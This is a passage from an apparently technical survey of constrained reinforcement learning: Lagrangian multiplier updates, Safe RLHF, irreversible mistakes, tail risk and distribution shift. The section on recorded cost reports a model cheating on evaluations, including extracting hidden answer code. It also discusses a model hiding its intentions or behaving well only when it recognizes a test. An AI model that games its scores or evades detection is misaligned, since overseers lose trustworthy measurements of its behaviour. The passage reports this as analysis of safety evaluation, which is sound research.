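With integral control alone, the cost oscillated or overshot its limit in most environments. Increasing $K_I$ reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, but the penalty then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 0.25$ or 1 damped the oscillations while keeping rewards high over a wide range of $K_I$. In four environments, with four runs per setting, it also lowered the positive violation summed over training for every $K_I$ below 0.1. The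 derivative term removed the initial overshoot in a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200.

Suppose the policy in the game with "fast" and "slow" makes multiplicative updates with steps of 0.01, and the penalty responds to each policy before the next update. With $K_I = 0.01$, small swings stay about the same size under integral control alone. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 1$ shrinks them to about 29 percent of their previous size every 1,000 rounds. The policy settles at exactly 50 percent "fast", because the proportional term is zero when the cost equals the budget. The regularised method in the last section settled at 51 percent.

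But the proportional term has no worst-case guarantee. If the excess alternates between 0.5 and $-0.5$, a term with $K_P = 1$ always moves the penalty in the wrong direction for the next round. This adds about 0.25 a round to the multiplier's regret, or about 2,500 after 10,000 rounds. A policy player that best-responds exactly in this game alternates like this, so proportional control wouldn't stop the alternation. The method relies on a policy that changes only slightly in each update, as PPO policies usually do.

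When the penalty stays above zero, the optimistic update from matching pennies is the same as a PID controller with $K_P = K_I$ and $K_D = 0$. Stooke and colleagues used a proportional gain much larger than the integral gain, for example $K_P = 1$ with $K_I = 0.01$.

The scale of the reward also matters. If every reward is ten times larger, the optimal penalty is also ten times larger, so a step size that worked before is now too small. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. In a simple navigation task, learning then proceeded almost identically whether rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

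Later tests in *Saute RL* (2022) were less favourable to the PID rule, showing no significant difference from the plain update even after substantial tuning. In a task where a simulated car has to reach goals, both gave the same mean reward. The PID rule had a lower mean cost, 13.7 compared with 16.7, but a higher 99th-percentile cost, 83 compared with 64.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared learned multipliers with fixed ones in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO policies with a wide range of fixed penalties on four simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The best fixed penalty differed from task to task, and only penalties close to it gave a high reward within the limit.

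Over the last 5 percent of training, online gradient descent matched the best fixed penalty in two tasks and did better in the other two. This would be surprising with exact best responses, because no policy within the budget can beat the optimum at $\lambda^*$. Spoor and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that a neural network's result depends on the path training takes. Starting with a low penalty may help by letting the robot learn the task before it learns to stay within the budget.

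The gradient-trained penalties oscillated. PID control could reduce the oscillation, but it was sensitive to its three coefficients and didn't consistently give better results. Spoor and colleagues also ask whether violations during training matter if the user can deploy the best policy found. That is reasonable for a simulation, but choosing the policy with the best noisy score tends to favour policies that scored well by luck.

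In other recent experiments, the effect of a learned multiplier also depended on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new task from a record of past episodes, without changing their weights. A multiplier lowered the mean cost in every environment except one with a simulated four-legged "ant". In a car task, an adaptive multiplier gave a violation rate 2.3 percentage points lower than a fixed one did, but also a lower reward.

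In the same experiments, a model in the ant environment with its multiplier set to zero had the same policy-training loss as the baseline, but its return was 61.9 lower and its cost was also lower. According to the paper, training variation can produce such differences. A comparison between two multiplier rules is therefore weak evidence unless it covers several training runs.

Many programs also replace online gradient descent with another optimizer. The experiments in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) update the penalty multiplier with Adam. Adam's first step depends only on the sign of the excess, so being 0.01 over budget raises the multiplier as much as being 10 over. Later steps scale the gradient using a running average of past squared gradients, which can move the multiplier in the wrong direction over time. Suppose the cost is 3 over budget in every third round and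 1 under in the others. If Adam has no momentum and its running average keeps only a tenth of its old value each round, each cycle of three rounds lowers the multiplier, even though the cost exceeds the budget on average. Users normally choose a longer memory, which makes the scale change slowly and this problem much less likely.

Computing the optimal multiplier exactly in each round wouldn't help either. The Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier, so the optimum is zero when the cost is under budget and the multiplier's cap when it is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding entropy to the policy's objective doesn't change this. They alter the multiplier's own objective so that the optimum can lie between zero and the cap, and report that the mean cost met its budget in all six settings they tested.

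*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates and compensates for unknown influences on the cost, and reports less oscillation in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses an augmented Lagrangian and reports that its policies met the cost limit on every task. The paper takes this as a sign of convergence to a saddle point, but a far too cautious policy would also meet the limit.

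### Safe RLHF and steps in log space

Developers use the same game to train language models. An episode is one prompt and one response, the reward measures how helpful the response is, and the cost measures how harmful it is. Both scores come from models trained on human judgements, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the cost model on human judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. It then uses PPO to maximize the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.

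In the standard model of such comparisons, the probability that people judge $y$ more harmful than $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c(y)-c(y'))}}.$$

Comparisons between responses depend only on the difference in cost, so adding 5 to every cost would leave them unchanged but could put a model far over budget. The training data therefore also need labels that mark single responses as safe or unsafe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) assumes that a response with cost $c$ is labeled "unsafe" with probability $1/(1+e^{-c})$, so a response with zero cost has a 50 percent chance of that label.

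As with the robot's falls, the budget usually applies to the average cost. Nine responses with cost $-1$ and one with cost 9 therefore meet a budget of zero, although the response with cost 9 is almost certainly unsafe. Du and colleagues also use the average because they consider a limit on every response too hard to enforce with neural networks.

Du and colleagues describe the multiplier update in Safe RLHF as subgradient descent, which would make it online gradient descent. But their own code, which builds on the Safe RLHF code, takes its steps on $\ln\lambda$, so Safe RLHF itself probably does the same. A gradient step on $\ln\lambda$ gives

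$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k e^{\eta\lambda_k g_k} \approx \lambda_k + \eta\lambda_k^2\, g_k.$$

Updating $u = \ln\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$ keeps the penalty positive without a projection, but it changes the multiplier's loss to $-g_k e^u$. This loss is concave when the policy is over budget ($g_k > 0$), so the convexity that the regret proof needs is missing exactly when the penalty has to rise.

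The effective step size is also $\eta\lambda^2$, so a small penalty rises very slowly. With $\eta = 0.04$ and an excess of 0.5 per round, the penalty takes about 5,000 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 1, compared with about 50 for online gradient descent. For small steps, the update is close to mirror descent with $\psi = -\ln\lambda$, which has its own regret bound, so total regret may still be low. But a model that becomes harmful after being safe for a long time could face almost no penalty for thousands of updates.

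### A primal-dual preference method

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Du and colleagues save memory by training only two models. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

DPO is possible because the objective also penalizes distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured by relative entropy with weight $\beta$. The best response to a penalty $\lambda$ then has a simple formula:

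$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}.$$

Du and colleagues first train a model $\pi_r$ on helpfulness comparisons alone. The formula with $\lambda = 0$ describes $\pi_r$, and dividing one version by the other gives

$$c(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The extra term cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt, so the second model can learn directly from harmfulness comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, one extra unit of cost should make a response $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times less likely relative to $\pi_r$.

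In each round of the theoretical algorithm, Du and colleagues train $\pi_k$ for the current penalty, ask people to label some of its responses, and estimate its average cost. They then apply online gradient descent to the penalty on the interval from 0 to $2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the limit on $\lambda^*$ from Slater's condition. The output is a mixture of all $K$ policies. If the penalty starts at $\rho$ and costs lie between $-C$ and $C$, their theorem bounds the shortfall in the objective and the violation, up to constants, by

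$$\frac{\rho C}{\sqrt K} + B \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{C}{\sqrt K} + \frac{B}{\rho}.$$

The first term in each bound comes from the multiplier's regret. The quantity $B$ combines the error in estimating the average cost with the error in learning rewards and costs from comparisons, so it corresponds to $\bar\varepsilon + \Lambda b$ above.

$B$ is the weak point for language models. To estimate a response's cost, the algorithm collects several safe-or-unsafe labels and inverts the formula for the probability of "unsafe". If that probability is 0.9 and there are ten labels, all ten are "unsafe" in 35 percent of cases, which makes the estimated cost infinite. The estimate is therefore biased and unbounded when there are few labels. The theorem includes an error term that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

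The other part of $B$ depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible prompts and responses, and it treats every prompt-response pair separately. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ ten-token responses, while the training set in the experiments has about 27,000 comparisons. An online version of the algorithm removes the dependence on coverage by exploring unfamiliar responses, but its bound becomes useful only when the number of rounds exceeds the number of prompt-response pairs.

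The experiments start from a version of Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. One version of the method keeps the multiplier fixed. The other starts from a model trained with a multiplier of 2 and learns the multiplier over 20 further training steps, using an existing cost model instead of human labels. The table gives average scores from separate reward and cost models on a public test set of safety-sensitive questions. Harmlessness is the cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better in both columns.

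| Multiplier | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, threshold 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| Learned, threshold 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| Learned, threshold 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| Learned, threshold 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |
| Fixed at 3 | 10.60 | 0.14 |

Du and colleagues chose the threshold of 1.495 and state that learning the multiplier clearly improved on fixing it at 2. Unless the printed scores contain an error, they are hard to reconcile with that claim and don't support learning the multiplier in this case. At the chosen threshold, the learned multiplier did worse on both measures than a multiplier fixed at 3. Raising the threshold from 1.4 to 1.5 also lowered the harmlessness score by 7 points, so the result depends heavily on a setting the user has to choose.

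Du and colleagues acknowledge that Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF, outperformed theirs on this test set. Beaver-v3 needed more memory, and Safe RLHF has no comparable theorem.

### Optimistic updates for language models

The mixture in Du and colleagues' theorem is impractical for models of this size because each policy is a complete language model. Li and colleagues therefore want a guarantee for the last model and use optimistic updates for both players.

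They first assume that the algorithm can choose any probability distribution over responses and compute every expectation exactly. They also assume that Slater's condition holds, all scores are bounded, and the reference model gives every response a probability of at least $p_{\min} > 0$. Under these assumptions, the distance of the last policy and multiplier from the optimum after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times $q^t$, for some $q$ below 1. They measure this distance by adding the relative entropy between the policies to the squared distance between the multipliers.

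For neural networks, they assume that each computed update is close to the exact natural-gradient update, and that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the log-probabilities. The bound then gains a term that approaches

$$\frac{2}{1-q}\times(\text{error per update}),$$

where the error also depends on $p_{\min}$. At $q = 0.999$, errors in single updates count 2,000 times. Language models do give every response a positive probability, but with $10^{45}$ possible responses, $p_{\min}$ can't exceed $10^{-45}$. The theorem therefore shows that the last model ends up near the optimum if the errors are small enough, without showing that they are small enough in practice.

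Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two responses. The first has a reward of 1, but the constraint limits its probability to 30 percent. With $\beta = 0.05$ and steps of 0.6, ordinary updates keep oscillating while optimistic ones converge. The oscillations persist partly because the steps are large. If both players update simultaneously and the steps are below about 0.24, the penalty for leaving the reference model is enough to damp small oscillations. With steps of 0.1, ordinary updates would shrink these oscillations to about 23 percent of their size every 1,000 rounds.

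The language-model experiment has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter starting model using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF, but deliberately chose steps large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. Their multiplier step size was 0.5, compared with 0.04 for Beaver-v3, and their language-model learning rate was about five times as high.

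The optimistic method met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the ordinary method became less safe by the end of training. Optimistic updates therefore worked better with larger steps in this experiment, but the comparison doesn't show whether they help at ordinary step sizes. Li and colleagues used the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation, so the scores measure performance on the training objective more directly than harm to users.

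| Condition | Theorem of Du and colleagues | Their learned-multiplier experiment | Theorem of Li and colleagues for networks | Their experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier update | Online gradient descent on $\lambda$ | Steps on $\ln\lambda$ | Optimistic steps on $\lambda$ | Optimistic steps on $\ln\lambda$ |
| Policy update | Exact optimum of the training loss in each round | 20 training steps in total | Nearly exact natural gradient | PPO-style steps |
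| Source of costs | Human labels | Cost model | Score models, taken as given | Cost model |
| Upper limit on the multiplier | Known from a Slater margin | Set to 10 by hand | None needed | None stated |

Some conditions are easier to meet. Slater's condition is plausible, because a model that refuses every harmful request should stay well within the budget, and a trained model's scores can be clipped to keep them bounded. But the theorem does not cover the multiplier's updates in either experiment, because the step is taken on $\ln\lambda$. The multiplier's half of the problem was the one that online gradient descent could have solved with a guarantee.

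## What must hold before low regret implies a safe policy

Suppose a developer trains a robot with a learned penalty, shows that regret and violation were low during training, and concludes that the robot is safe to use. The conclusion can be wrong if the developer deploys a bad policy from a good mixture, or if a neural network responds poorly to the penalty. Even without those problems, the conclusion assumes that the robot can recover from its mistakes, that the recorded cost is the real harm, that the average cost is what matters, that conditions in use match those in training, and that training lasted long enough for the bound to be small compared with the harm.

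### Mistakes without recovery

In the first round, a learner must choose between two doors that it cannot tell apart. Behind one (Heaven) it earns 1 in every later round, behind the other (Hell) it earns 0, and it can never come back. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. If the learner takes the left door with probability $p$, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is $(1-p)(T-1)$ when Heaven is on the left and $p(T-1)$ when Heaven is on the right. One of these is at least $(T-1)/2$, so no learner has sublinear regret in both cases.

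Regret bounds for MDPs usually exclude this problem by assumption. Many assume that the learner returns to the start after every episode. With a reset every ten rounds, the learner could try each door once and lose only nine units in total. A reset costs nothing in a simulator, but somebody has to repair or replace a real robot that has fallen down a stairwell, and the regret doesn't include that expense.

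Some papers instead measure regret only on the states the learner has reached, which leaves out the harm from a ruinous first move, just as standard regret did in Arora and colleagues' example.

Letting the robot make its mistakes in a laboratory or simulator, where they do no lasting damage, solves the problem only if the training conditions cover those in use. That is a separate assumption, and Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in use that it never met in the laboratory.

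### Asking a mentor

A learner can avoid catastrophe if someone who knows which actions are safe will answer its questions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do in the current situation. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run, and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

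Sublinear regret is too weak here. If the risk of catastrophe is $1/\sqrt T$ in each round, the average risk goes to zero as $T$ grows. But with 10,000 rounds, the risk is 1 percent per round, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 in $10^{44}$. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero while the learner asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds.

To decide when to ask, the learner needs some way to apply old answers to new situations. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action for a similar situation is almost as safe as the mentor's action for the present one. If $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

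$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

This isn't enough on its own. The paper proves that any learner that asks a sublinear number of questions has worst-case regret that tends to 1, so in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. An example shows why. The interval from 0 to 1 is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin flip decides which of two actions is perfectly safe in each section. The other action carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to $1/20{,}000$ in the middle, which satisfies the condition with $L=1$.

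Now suppose the learner faces a million random situations and asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and can only guess there. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of $1/40{,}000$ each time. Its chance of getting through all million situations safely is about 1 in 77,000, although no single mistake is very dangerous.

Guarantees are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class qualifies if it has finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many prediction mistakes an adversary can force. It also qualifies if it has finite VC dimension, a weaker measure of complexity, provided the adversary can't concentrate the situations too heavily in a small region. The 2024 algorithm runs multiplicative weights over the policies in the class to limit the number of mistakes. To limit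 the harm from any one mistake, it asks the mentor before taking an action unless it finds a similar past situation in which the mentor chose the same action.

When $n$ numbers describe each situation, the 2024 rates give an added risk of catastrophe over the entire run of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, up to logarithms and other parameters, with about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions. The method in the 2025 paper asks fewer questions but allows a higher risk. With $n=1$ and a million rounds, the 2024 rates give 100,000 questions and an added risk of 1 percent, while the 2025 rates give about 32,000 questions and 3.2 percent. These figures are rough because they leave out constants.

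The 2025 paper also answers a question that the 2024 paper left open, whether a learner can earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Its regret compares the learner's own path with the path that the mentor would have taken from the same start, so a learner in Hell is charged for every round it spends there. A wrong turn can cost at most one unit in each of $T$ rounds. Multiplying the added risk by $T$ therefore gives a bound on the lost reward, apart from a smaller term for ordinary mistakes. Regret and the number of questions are both of order

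$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Per round, both are $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which is also the rate for the added risk of catastrophe. The table gives this quantity for several values of $n$.

| Numbers describing a situation | After a million rounds | After a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

When ten numbers describe a situation, getting down to 1 percent takes $10^{44}$ rounds. A camera image has thousands of numbers, although a good encoding might need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It learns only from the questions it asks, and they expect that recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably. It also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector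 exists.

The mentor must also be safe. If it would eventually cause a catastrophe, a learner that matches it can cause one too. But the theorems show that learning is possible even when some mistakes are irreversible, as long as the learner can get help before it acts.

### Recorded cost and real harm

Every bound on constraint violation applies only to the numbers used to update the multiplier, so it does not cover any harm not included in those numbers.

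Adding one action, "masked", to the game with "fast" and "slow" shows how bad this can be. "Masked" has the same reward of 1 and the same real cost of 1 as "fast", but the sensor doesn't register the damage, so its recorded cost is 0. The budget is 0.5. The policy player values "masked" as much as "fast" when the penalty is zero and more when the penalty is higher, and always values it more than "slow".

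The learner can therefore play "masked" in every round with zero regret and zero positive violation. The last policy is the same as all the others, so no policy in a mixture of them is worse than the rest. But the real cost is twice the budget in every round.

The bound with error terms from the previous section allows for this because it includes the bias $b$ of the cost estimate. But $b$ is 1 here, and with a cap of 2 the bound on the average violation is at least 2, which is more than the largest possible violation of 0.5. The cost estimate has to be accurate for the policies that training finds, not just for typical policies, because training favours policies whose recorded cost is too low.

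An AI model's measured abilities can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In June, for example, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

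| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows, but the highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. The post contains no regret bound, and a time horizon isn't a safety cost. But a developer who trained a model on such scores, counting undetected cheating as success, would have a regret bound for the wrong quantity.

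One remedy is to have people inspect a random sample of episodes for harm that the automatic score missed, which works if they can recognize that harm. METR is reassured that OpenAI detected and reported its model's misbehaviour, and partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to evade detection. A low recorded cost is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the record itself was used in training.

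### A small average with a dangerous tail

Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 0.01 in every episode, and another incurs no cost in 99 percent of episodes and a cost of 1 in the rest. Their expected costs are equal, so the Lagrangian penalizes them equally for any multiplier. This makes sense if the costs measure scratches on paintwork, but not if a cost of 1 means a death and 0.01 means a bruise.

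Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes the two policies. $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. At $\alpha = 0.01$, it is 0.01 for the steady policy and 1 for the risky one. The size of this difference depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the risky policy's CVaR falls to 0.1 because nine tenths of the episodes in that worst fraction cost nothing.

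In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes for five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. Policies from constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that limits expected cost, had a mean cost of 19, but their worst 10 percent of episodes averaged 139. This was the only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task with a mean below the budget, and the result comes from three training runs. The other eight had means between 47 and 87, so they failed even the constraint on expected cost.

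Costs can't be negative in these tasks, so there is a simple way to turn a bound on the mean into a bound on the tail. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes can't contribute more than the whole mean, and therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

A mean cost below 2.5 guarantees that the worst 10 percent of costs average less than 25. The ordinary theory then applies with a tenth of the budget, though the smaller budget may reduce reward.

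That loss varies widely between tasks. In two simulated locomotion tasks, Tetteh and Fleming found that Lagrangian methods trained with smaller budgets brought the tail below 25 and kept a high reward. In navigation among many hazards, stronger penalties drove the reward towards zero, while the worst 10 percent still averaged above roughly 130. A tail of 130 implies a mean of at least 13, so the mean stayed far above 2.5. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They say this explanation fits the data, but their navigation experiments don't isolate the cause.

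A learner can also constrain CVaR directly. A standard formula writes it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t\left\{t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-t)\big]\right\}.$$

If we fix $t$, the expression in braces is an ordinary expected cost that the learner incurs at the end of the episode, so the state has to include the cost so far. The expression is never below CVaR, so keeping it within budget is enough, and we can update the multiplier by online gradient descent as before. But a single episode can now exceed the budget by about $1/\alpha$ times as much. The regret bound grows by the same factor, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$, which is 100 for the worst 10 percent and 10,000 for the worst 1 percent.

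Published regret bounds for tail risk have a similar dependence. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave the first ones for a broad class of objectives that includes CVaR. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023), which improves on an earlier CVaR bound, gives that bound as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{S^3AHK}$$

up to logarithms, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $K$ episodes. Both papers make CVaR the objective instead of a constraint on something else.

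Iterated CVaR is a stricter measure that applies to the worst outcomes at every step of the episode. The regret bound in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the smaller of two factors. One is large if some states are hard to reach, and the other is $1/\sqrt{\alpha^{H-1}}$. With ten steps ($H = 10$) and $\alpha = 0.1$, the second factor is about 32,000. A very cautious learner has to know what happens in dangerous states, and it may take a long time to reach one. The bound may overstate the difficulty, because the lower bound in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) grows only like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is about 3.2 for the same $\alpha$.

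Results for actual CVaR constraints exist in simpler settings. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options with normally distributed outcomes. If no option meets the constraint, the learner's regret in terms of risk grows only logarithmically. Assuming a normal distribution helps a great deal, because its mean and variance determine its tail, and the learner can estimate both without ever seeing a disastrous outcome.

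*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) studies a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. It measures regret against the best policy that meets a CVaR limit. It also proves that, once the planner has visited every internal node enough times, if the estimated CVaR is within the limit, then with high probability the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. A user needs this second guarantee for safety because the regret counts only lost reward.

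Rare harm also makes the multiplier's updates erratic. If the permitted rate is one harmful episode in 1,000 and each update uses 100 episodes, a policy exactly at the limit shows no harm in about 90 percent of updates. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, find that estimates based on counting harmful episodes or on CVaR become unstable at low permitted rates. They instead use Cantelli's inequality to bound the probability of a high cost from its mean and variance, and report steadier behaviour when costs are dense. If the only cost is a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet, the estimated mean and variance are both zero, so this method doesn't help.

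### States that the learner itself visits

A policy's errors affect which states it reaches next, so a low error rate on one set of states may not carry over to the states it reaches in use. *Imitation learning*, where a program learns to copy an expert, is a simple case of this problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a regret bound can solve it.

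Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of an expert, and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits. One mistake may take the car to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove. Because the program has no examples to follow there, it may go wrong in every remaining step. Over $H$ steps with costs between 0 and 1, the extra cost can be of order $H^2\varepsilon$. For $H = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $H^2\varepsilon$ is 100.

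Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects training data by running the program's own policy. In each iteration, the current policy $\pi_i$ produces some trajectories, the expert labels every visited state with the right action, and the program trains the next policy on all the data so far. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error rate of policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. DAgger is then follow-the-leader on the losses $\ell_i$. Follow-the-leader can fail badly on linear losses, but the analysis assumes strongly convex losses, for which it has low regret. Online gradient descent or any other algorithm with sublinear regret would also work.

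If the average regret after $N$ iterations is $\gamma_N$, then

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) \le \min_\pi \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N.$$

Each term on the left is a policy's error rate on the states it visits itself, which is what matters when it drives alone. At least one of the $N$ policies is as good as the average, and so is a policy drawn at random, in expectation. The losses depend on the learner's policy, which helps here because it provides examples from the states where the learner needs them.

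Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the first term on the right, the error rate of the best fixed policy on all the visited states. The extra cost of the best policy found is at most about $uH\varepsilon_N$, where $u$ is an upper bound on how much one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can steer back to the road within a few steps, $u$ might be 5, and the bound for $H = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon_N = 0.0001$ is 0.5 instead of 100. But this improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the road runs along a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $H$, which brings the bound back to 100.

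If the error rates are known exactly, DAgger needs on the order of $uH$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors. If each iteration samples only a few trajectories, the bound requires on the order of $u^2H^2\ln(1/\delta)$ iterations for a failure probability of $\delta$. In the example, $u^2H^2$ alone is 25 million. The learner also makes mistakes while it trains, which was harmless in the two video games where Ross and colleagues tested it.

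*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) adds that people often train complex policies on large datasets by gradient descent, so the analysis of online gradient descent is the relevant one in practice.

### Changed conditions

DAgger accounts for the states that the policy itself reaches, but only in the training environment. If a driving policy trained on dry roads is used on icy ones, it reaches different states, which neither the expert's labels nor the regret bound covers.

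The robot at the door has the same difficulty, even without imitation. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to choose between the stairs and the ramp. If it falls on the stairs one time in ten, it meets its budget of 0.05 falls on average. In winter the stairs are wet and it falls on them one time in five, so the same policy averages 0.1 falls, twice the budget. More training in summer wouldn't have helped.

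Small changes do have limited effects. Suppose that at every step the probabilities of the next state differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation, meaning that the probability of any set of next states changes by no more than $\delta$. The chance that the paths have separated within $h$ steps is at most $h\delta$. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the expected total cost then changes by at most

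$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} h\delta \le \frac{H^2\delta}{2}.$$

For $\delta = 0.0001$, this is 0.5 with 100 steps and 50 with 1,000 steps. A guarantee for a short task can therefore still hold after a slight change in the environment, but we need to know a limit on the size of the change.

Developers can also train a policy in many randomly drawn environments, such as some with wet floors and some with dry ones. A regret bound for the whole collection then applies, on average, to new environments drawn from the same distribution, but not to kinds of floor that the distribution leaves out.

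In the extreme case, a state never occurs in training. The occupancy measure then does not determine the policy's actions in that state, yet the policy may start there when it is deployed.

A capable model might recognize the difference between training and use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, though this doesn't show that it would behave worse elsewhere. A policy that behaves well only when it recognizes a test can still satisfy a regret bound in training, because the bound covers only the losses incurred there.

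### How many rounds rare harm requires

Take $GD = 1$, so that online gradient descent bounds the average regret by $1/\sqrt T$, and suppose the average violation has the same bound. To guarantee an average of at most one in a million, we need

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} \le 10^{-6}, \quad\text{or}\quad T \ge 10^{12}.$$

At one round a second, that takes about 31,700 years. A simulator that runs a million rounds a second would need less than 12 days, but the guarantee would then cover only the simulator.

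An average of one harmful request in a million may also be too many. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would have 100 harmful ones a day.

These are upper bounds, so a particular run may do much better. In the earlier game with "fast" and "slow", the violation was a quarter of the bound. Under the bound of $1 + \ln T$ for curved losses, only about 18 million rounds would be enough, but that bound doesn't cover the multiplier, whose loss is linear.

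Testing one fixed policy takes far fewer episodes than waiting for a regret bound. If the probability of harm in an episode is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5 percent when $n$ reaches about $3/p$, so about $3/p$ episodes without harm rule out a harm rate of $p$ or more at 95 percent confidence.

| Largest acceptable average | Rounds for a bound of $1/\sqrt T$ | Harmless test episodes |
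|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 trillion | 3 million |

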